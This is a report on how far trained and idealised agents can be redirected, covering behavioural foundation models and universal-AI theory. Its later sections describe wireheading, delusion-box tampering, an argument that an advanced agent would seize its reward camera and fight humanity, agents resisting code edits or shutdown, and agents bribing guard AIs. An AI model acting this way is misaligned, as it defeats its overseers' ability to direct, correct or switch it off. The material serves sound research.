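Sometimes nobody can label the states in advance, for instance when the reward is a user's direct feedback. The agent then has to act to find out what earns reward, and *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) proposes using the model's own policies for this search. The agent's first attempt at a goal may also be mediocre. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a few tens of episodes of practice improved performance by 10–40%.

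### The same agents in a changed world

Suppose somebody fills the corridor to the study with boxes, so going right gives the robot only 3 units of time in the study instead of 6. If the robot gets a reward of 1 per unit of time in the kitchen and 2 in the study, going left yields a total of 8 and going right yields 6. The robot still goes right, because its table describes the old corridor.

Training in several worlds doesn't solve the problem if the agent can't tell them apart. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forward-backward model averages its predictions over all the worlds in its training data.

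Suppose the left door leads to the target in half the buildings and the right door does in the other half. The correct door gives 8 units of time at the target and the wrong one gives none, while a detour through the garden gives 5 in every building. Each door averages 4 units and the detour averages 5, so the robot always takes the detour, which is never the best route. The detour would be a sensible compromise if the robot could not tell which building it was in, but a robot that remembered bumping into a locked door could do better.

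Bobrin and colleagues therefore add a network that uses a short record of random, unrewarded exploration to summarise how the current world works. They compare this version with the original model and with one that receives a label identifying each training world. Scores are comparable only within a task.

| Task and worlds | Original model | With world labels | With exploration record (best version) |
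|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target, training mazes | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Reaching a target, new mazes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Walking in wind, training directions | 390 | 780 | 740 |
| Walking in wind, new directions | 250 | 50 | 640 |
| Scene with varied friction, training values | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Scene with varied friction, new values | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The labels made the agent excellent in its 30 training mazes but nearly useless in new ones. An agent can therefore succeed in many worlds without being able to cope with an unfamiliar one.

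Even in its training mazes, the original model did no better than an agent that moved at random. In a simpler environment, Bobrin and colleagues found that the same method learned to reach the target when they trained it on each layout separately, but not when they mixed the layouts. Adding worlds that an agent can't tell apart can therefore reduce its ability to achieve goals in any of them. The walking task has only one goal, to move forward as fast as possible, so those scores measure world breadth alone.

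Smaller changes hurt performance less. Jeen and colleagues tested a range of goals with three simulated bodies. They trained the models with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values. At the usual values, the ordinary forward-backward model matched their benchmark, a model trained without hidden changes, for two of the three bodies. At twice the usual values, which is outside the training range, it fell short of the benchmark for all three. In every case, a version with a memory of recent observations and actions did about as well as the other methods or better.

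Moving a wall is presumably worse for a trained agent than making its body slightly heavier, because the wall can block the old route completely, while the heavier body can still use much the same gait.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on a real humanoid robot. They trained a forward-backward model in simulation while randomly varying masses, friction and other physical properties. Users can give the model a reward function to maximize, a pose to reach or a motion to imitate. The robot recovered from kicks and shoves, and the model's scores changed by less than 7% when they tested it in a different simulator.

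Training for this robustness may have worsened performance. The model trained under varied physics did about 2% worse at imitating motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at maximising rewards than a model trained and tested under one fixed set of physical conditions. But the comparison model also had information about the robot's state that the other model's policy lacked, so the varied physics may not explain the whole difference.

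In another test, Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso. When the robot tried to stand on one leg, it became unstable and hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better z, the list of numbers that describes the goal, without changing the networks. With the new z, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

The intended task was still to stand on one leg, and only the world had changed, yet the solution was to give the robot a different goal. Here a change of goal makes up for a change of world in practice, but this works only if the model already has a suitable behaviour for some z.

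### Varying worlds and goals together

XLand is a large space of simulated 3D games that DeepMind built to train and test agents on both varied worlds and varied goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) build each task from a world, a goal for every player and policies for the other players. The goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its goal as an input and does not observe its reward, so it can recognise success only by comparing what it sees with the goal.

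A world in XLand is a starting arrangement of terrain, objects, players and gadgets. The movement rules stay the same and objects have similar physical properties throughout, so these tasks would not test whether an agent could cope with heavier limbs or a slippery floor. The other players are also part of the world from the agent's point of view, because their policies affect what happens but not what counts as success.

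Stooke and colleagues found that training on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce a broadly capable agent, so they kept adjusting the mix based on the agent's performance. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve. It also did well at versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that were not in its training. These results are good evidence that one agent can have both kinds of breadth when the physical rules stay the same.

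Earning some reward is a low bar, though, because a player gets reward for every moment its goal holds, even if it soon loses the sphere it was supposed to keep. Stooke and colleagues therefore also use percentiles of normalised scores, which make it harder for high scores on some tasks to hide failures on others.

The agent could also learn new tasks from rewards. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task often improved its performance greatly, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. Testing an agent this way comes closer to measuring retargetability than a single test score does, because it measures how much training an agent with some skill needs for a new task.

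When a test changes the world, the goal and the other players all at once, we can't tell which change caused a low score. Reinforcement-learning researchers often separate changes to the world from changes to the goal. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) distinguishes research on many tasks in one environment from research on one task in changing environments. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats a new reward function and new dynamics as separate problems.

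*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) presents Labyrinth, a benchmark for agents that learn by imitating examples. Experimenters can control a maze's structure, starting point and goal position independently, so they could test how an agent handles new mazes and new goal positions, separately and together.

The combined test is necessary because an agent could pass the other two and still fail it. Suppose an agent has a complete map of the familiar mazes and knows a trick for reaching the top right corner of any maze. It can find new goals in the familiar mazes and the usual corner in new ones. But if the goal is in the middle of a new maze, neither the map nor the trick will help.

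## Can others set the goal of an agent that maximises reward?

Other people can direct an agent that maximises reward as long as they control its reward channel, but they can't change its final goal. If someone stops rewarding AIXI for vacuuming and starts rewarding it for washing dishes, it will soon switch to washing dishes. Its final goal is still reward, so if it finds a way to get more reward without washing anything, it will do that instead. Trained agents may be different, because reward can shape their behaviour without becoming their goal. The household examples and the figures calculated from published formulas are original to this report.

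### When the agent can reach the reward channel

Legg and Hutter concede that an agent in full control of its rewards would give itself the maximum, and they compare this to a person taking drugs. Researchers call this behaviour in agents wireheading. Hibbard (2011) explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the name comes from rats that neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users tried to train it to do.

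*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid with one tile where an agent can alter its own sensors. An agent that steps on it can make every later reward read about 10^16, far more than anything else in the grid gives.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking. Suppose a robot gets reward for a clear floor and pushes the rubbish under the rug. The measurement works as intended, but the designer chose a poor measure. If the robot instead covers the camera that checks the floor, it is wireheading, because it interferes with the measurement itself. Folding removes this distinction, because nothing in the combined environment marks which rewards came from such interference.

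Suppose a robot can get a reward of at most 0.01 in each of 100 cycles. If it cleans honestly, it gets 90% of that, for a total of 0.90. If it spends the first cycle covering the camera with a picture of a clean floor, it gets nothing in that cycle and 0.01 in each of the other 99, for a total of 0.99. The total reward is within Legg and Hutter's limit in both cases, and this environment adds more to the Υ of the robot that covers the camera. An agent can therefore raise its universal intelligence by making itself harder to direct.

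### The delusion box

Goals that don't involve reward can have the same weakness, as Ring and Orseau showed in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They add to the environment a delusion box, which can change the agent's observations before the agent receives them. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program, which the box runs on whatever the rest of the environment produces. They then compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but score histories differently.

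| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward up to a fixed horizon | Sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Shows itself the shortest sequence that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | Avoids constant use |

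For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle, since it pays 1 if the box exists. Leaving the box alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle, being 67% sure that the box exists is enough for the agent to tamper, and if it earns 0.9, being 91% sure is enough. The owner can therefore delay the tampering by raising the reward for honest work, but can't prevent it, because the agent can become more certain by exploring.

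The goal-seeking agent may need much less certainty. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. Suppose its goal is to see a clean kitchen, which requires at least five actions if done honestly but only two observations if faked. Ring and Orseau's formula then gives a certainty threshold of 2^(2−5), or one in eight. Removing the goal from the reward channel doesn't protect the goal if the agent still judges success by what it observes.

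The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it wrote the box's program, so the output gives it no new information about the rest of the environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best choice for general AI. It behaves as designed, but the design gives nobody a way to tell it what to do. It would study the kitchen, but would wash a dish only if doing so gave it new information.

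The reward-seeking agent only has to fake its reward, so it can still see the world. Ring and Orseau show why this matters by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the code can only stay as it is or turn into a program that always gets a reward of 0. The agent then gets the maximum reward exactly as long as its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Such an agent would presumably resist an owner who tried to give it a new goal by editing its code, if it expected the edited program to collect less reward.

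### Why an advanced agent might tamper with its reward

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an agent could work out for itself the advantages of tampering, even if its rewards had always been accurate. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

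Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera films. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis.

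From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would not survive this.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

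1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the camera hypothesis as far less plausible than the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
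6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control, if winning is possible.

Even a slight suspicion can make the test worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per cycle under either hypothesis, and controlling the camera earns 1 per cycle if the camera hypothesis is true. The test takes 10 cycles, during which the agent earns nothing. If the agent has N cycles left and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p, it expects 0.6N without the test and (N − 10)(0.6 + 0.4p) with it. The test is worthwhile when

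p > 15/(N − 10)

For 1,000 cycles, the threshold is about 1.5%. If the camera hypothesis takes five more bits to describe than the box hypothesis, an agent with AIXI's prior gives the camera hypothesis a probability of about 3% and runs the test. With seven more bits, the probability is about 0.8% and the agent doesn't run it. But each doubling of N roughly halves the threshold, so the designer would need about one more bit of bias per doubling to prevent the test.

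The formula also shows why short-sighted agents are safer. With 20 cycles left, the threshold is 150%, so the agent never runs the test. Cohen suggests building agents that care only about the near future. One version puts the agent in a sealed room with its operator and counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, but it would have no reason to influence what happens outside the room after the operator leaves. However, nobody could give such an agent a long project to run by itself.

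A chess program is safe for a different reason. It would not spend time testing whether its reward comes from a computer on Earth that records the result, because the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is far simpler.

The interviewers ask why the agent would take over the world when it could just change a number in its own memory. Cohen replies that people would notice and switch it off, so it would have to secure the computer as well. The interviewers also suggest that someone could show the agent the sheet of paper in training and press a button to signal that this reward doesn't count. Cohen answers that a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis would survive, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough such signals might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to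 explore this.

Using other advanced agents as guards might not help either. Cohen expects that the agent could offer them maximum reward forever in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over, because people would switch them off if they tried anything harmful. This is reassuring about weak agents, but it makes their good behaviour poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave. An agent may wash the dishes while its owner can switch it off, whether or not it would seize the channel if it could.

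### Goals about the world

People can care about things they aren't currently observing. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness from his mental model of the world, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make this model inaccurate. He proposes that artificial agents should work the same way. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the model's internal states:

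u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, P(z | h, q) is its probability given the visible history h, and u_q is the utility of z and h together.

In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The switch s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on, except that it does the opposite 1% of the time. The agent sees s and v, unless it uses a delusion box to choose what it sees. It scores 1 whenever its action matches r, which it never sees.

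An agent that keeps watching can always match r, because r is the value that s had one step earlier. An agent that blinds itself has to extrapolate, and the random errors gradually spoil its predictions. After 100 steps, it would match r only about 66% of the time. Hibbard proves that his agent does not use the box. He notes that this result depends on the randomness, because an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world no longer needs to observe it. He supports the approach with examples like this one and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

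Replacing a utility with its expected value can also hide what the agent loses through ignorance. Suppose watering plant A is worth 0.6, while watering plant B is worth 1 if its hidden pipe is clear and 0 if it is blocked, with equal probability. The agent expects 0.5 from B, so it waters A. If the pipe was clear, someone who knew this would have watered B and got 0.4 more. But if the reward for B is always its expected value of 0.5, even someone who knew about the pipe would choose A, and the loss disappears. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the general point that this replacement preserves expected utility but not regret, the gap between the agent and one that knows its environment from the start.

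Stating the goal is the harder problem for Hibbard's approach, because the designer has to do it before the agent has learned its model. The designer can't point to r in advance, so Hibbard describes it as the variable that the agent doesn't observe. After a training period, the agent looks in its model for something that fits this description, and may find no match or several. A more realistic goal, such as keeping John Smith healthy, requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health in whatever model it has learned.

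Hibbard accepts that this can't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment. He argues that using rewards has the same problem, because knowing that they accurately indicate what the agent should do is already significant knowledge. Still, a description that works in our physical world would match nothing in most of the environments Υ covers. The model also has to be accurate, though *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

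In principle, a designer could retarget such an agent by replacing "John Smith" with another name and keeping everything the agent has learned. But the agent might not cooperate, because it can predict that John Smith will get less help once it cares about someone else's health. Hibbard shows that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their own utility functions. A built-in goal therefore gives the designer control at the start but may be harder to change later.

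### Final goals as parameters

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter give a similar reason for replacing reward with general utility functions. They suggest that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. They therefore want a class of agents whose final goals are parameters, so that a user could specify the utility function as a separate module. They also note that AIXI's focus on reward reflected the promise of reinforcement learning, whereas developers now pre-train frontier systems mainly to predict the next token.

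Such an agent has no separate reward signal to seize. But Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions score histories of actions and perceptions, so a goal that depends only on perceptions is as vulnerable to a delusion box as the goal of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. A utility function could give 0 to every history in which the agent uses the box, but whoever writes the function would have to know in advance which actions operate the box. The underlying difficulty is that the utility function refers to actions and observations and not to the world itself, which Kosoy calls the ontology problem in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*.

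Whoever specifies the utility function may also have to decide how much a history is worth if it ends early. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 each time. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, because the agent gets nothing after the end. If the utility function also counted the rewards the agent would have received by continuing, always taking action 2 would be worth 2. So the same agent could avoid being switched off or be indifferent to it, depending on a choice that the user might not notice.

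### Agents inside their environments

AIXI is defined as an agent outside its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game. Events in the game can't rewrite the player. But a real agent runs on a computer that other people can access, so they can edit its goal directly.

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), put the whole agent inside the environment, which stores, changes and runs its code. Let πₜ be the state of the agent's part of the environment at time t. Its value is

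V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) [γₜ₊₁ u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

where ρ gives the probability of each possible next state, u is the utility function and γₜ₊₁ is the weight of that moment. The most intelligent agent is the starting program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

The formula has no separate actions, observations or rewards. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the environment is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and the agent is a block of these cells. The utility function might count the cells that are on in the whole grid. This function helps determine which program is best, but that program doesn't have to represent it.

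Unlike Υ, this framework can describe retargeting, because the environment could contain an engineer. The table and the route-finder, which had the same Υ, would then have different futures. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI can't predict that people will update its code.

A drawback of this realism is that no reward-maximising agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Kosoy finds the framework too general unless ρ is restricted, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Someone must also choose u.

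Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change to AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" uses one universal prior to predict both its actions and its perceptions, as if the same laws produced both. They test it in an environment with nothing to observe, where one button always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Ordinary AIXI always assigns at least some fixed positive probability to the correct sequence of rewards, whichever buttons it presses. For joint AIXI, they prove that this probability shrinks to 0 for some endless sequence of presses. An agent with this fault might never become certain which button its owner was rewarding.

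Rescaling the prior so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1 fixes the problem in every deterministic environment. It is an open question whether some version of this works in random environments. The failure may also never occur in practice, because the proof relies on an adversary choosing the button presses, and joint AIXI might never press the buttons in that order. Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which gives the agent and its possible environments access to the same oracle, so that the agent can consider worlds as complex as itself. But this agent still has unlimited computing power.

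### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Alexander Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Rewards determine how training changes the agent, which may end up with some other goal, or with nothing much like a goal. An interviewer on Hear This Idea compares this to dog breeding. Breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter eventually produces well-behaved dogs, although none of them knows about the selection or wants to be selected.

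Cohen replies that an agent that moves between unfamiliar tasks has to learn what counts as success as it goes, so it must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal. Such an agent could interfere with those observations whether or not anyone calls them reward. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

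Human evolution seems to be a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but most people don't make that their goal. Cohen responds that evolution is slow and can test only what actually happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test an agent on imagined situations and correct the agent before those situations arise.

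Turner's objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but it fits the CoinRun agents much better. Cohen's first reply doesn't cover those agents, because they never saw their rewards and so couldn't learn about their goal while acting. However, he expects such agents to be of limited use for some tasks.

An agent can wirehead without successfully maximising reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimisation on a satiation signal, which puts a provable cap on the total reward. In both tasks, the agents relieved their simulated needs and ended the episode without solving the task, although a perfect reward-maximiser would have solved it at every setting checked. This supports Turner's distinction between what training rewards and what an agent learns to do, but also shows that tampering can occur without the kind of planning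 that Cohen describes.

If Turner is right, building a goal into the environment describes how people score agents, and the agents need not want to achieve that goal. The mathematics of Υ is compatible with this, since even Deep Blue, which ignores its rewards, can get a high V at chess.

An owner can redirect AIXI by changing the rewards, but AIXI's final goal stays the same. If a trained robot no longer learns and doesn't perceive its rewards, changing them has no effect until someone trains it again. More training could give it a new final goal, but not necessarily the intended one. For example, a robot rewarded for washing dishes might learn to empty the sink, which it could do by putting the dirty plates back in the cupboard.
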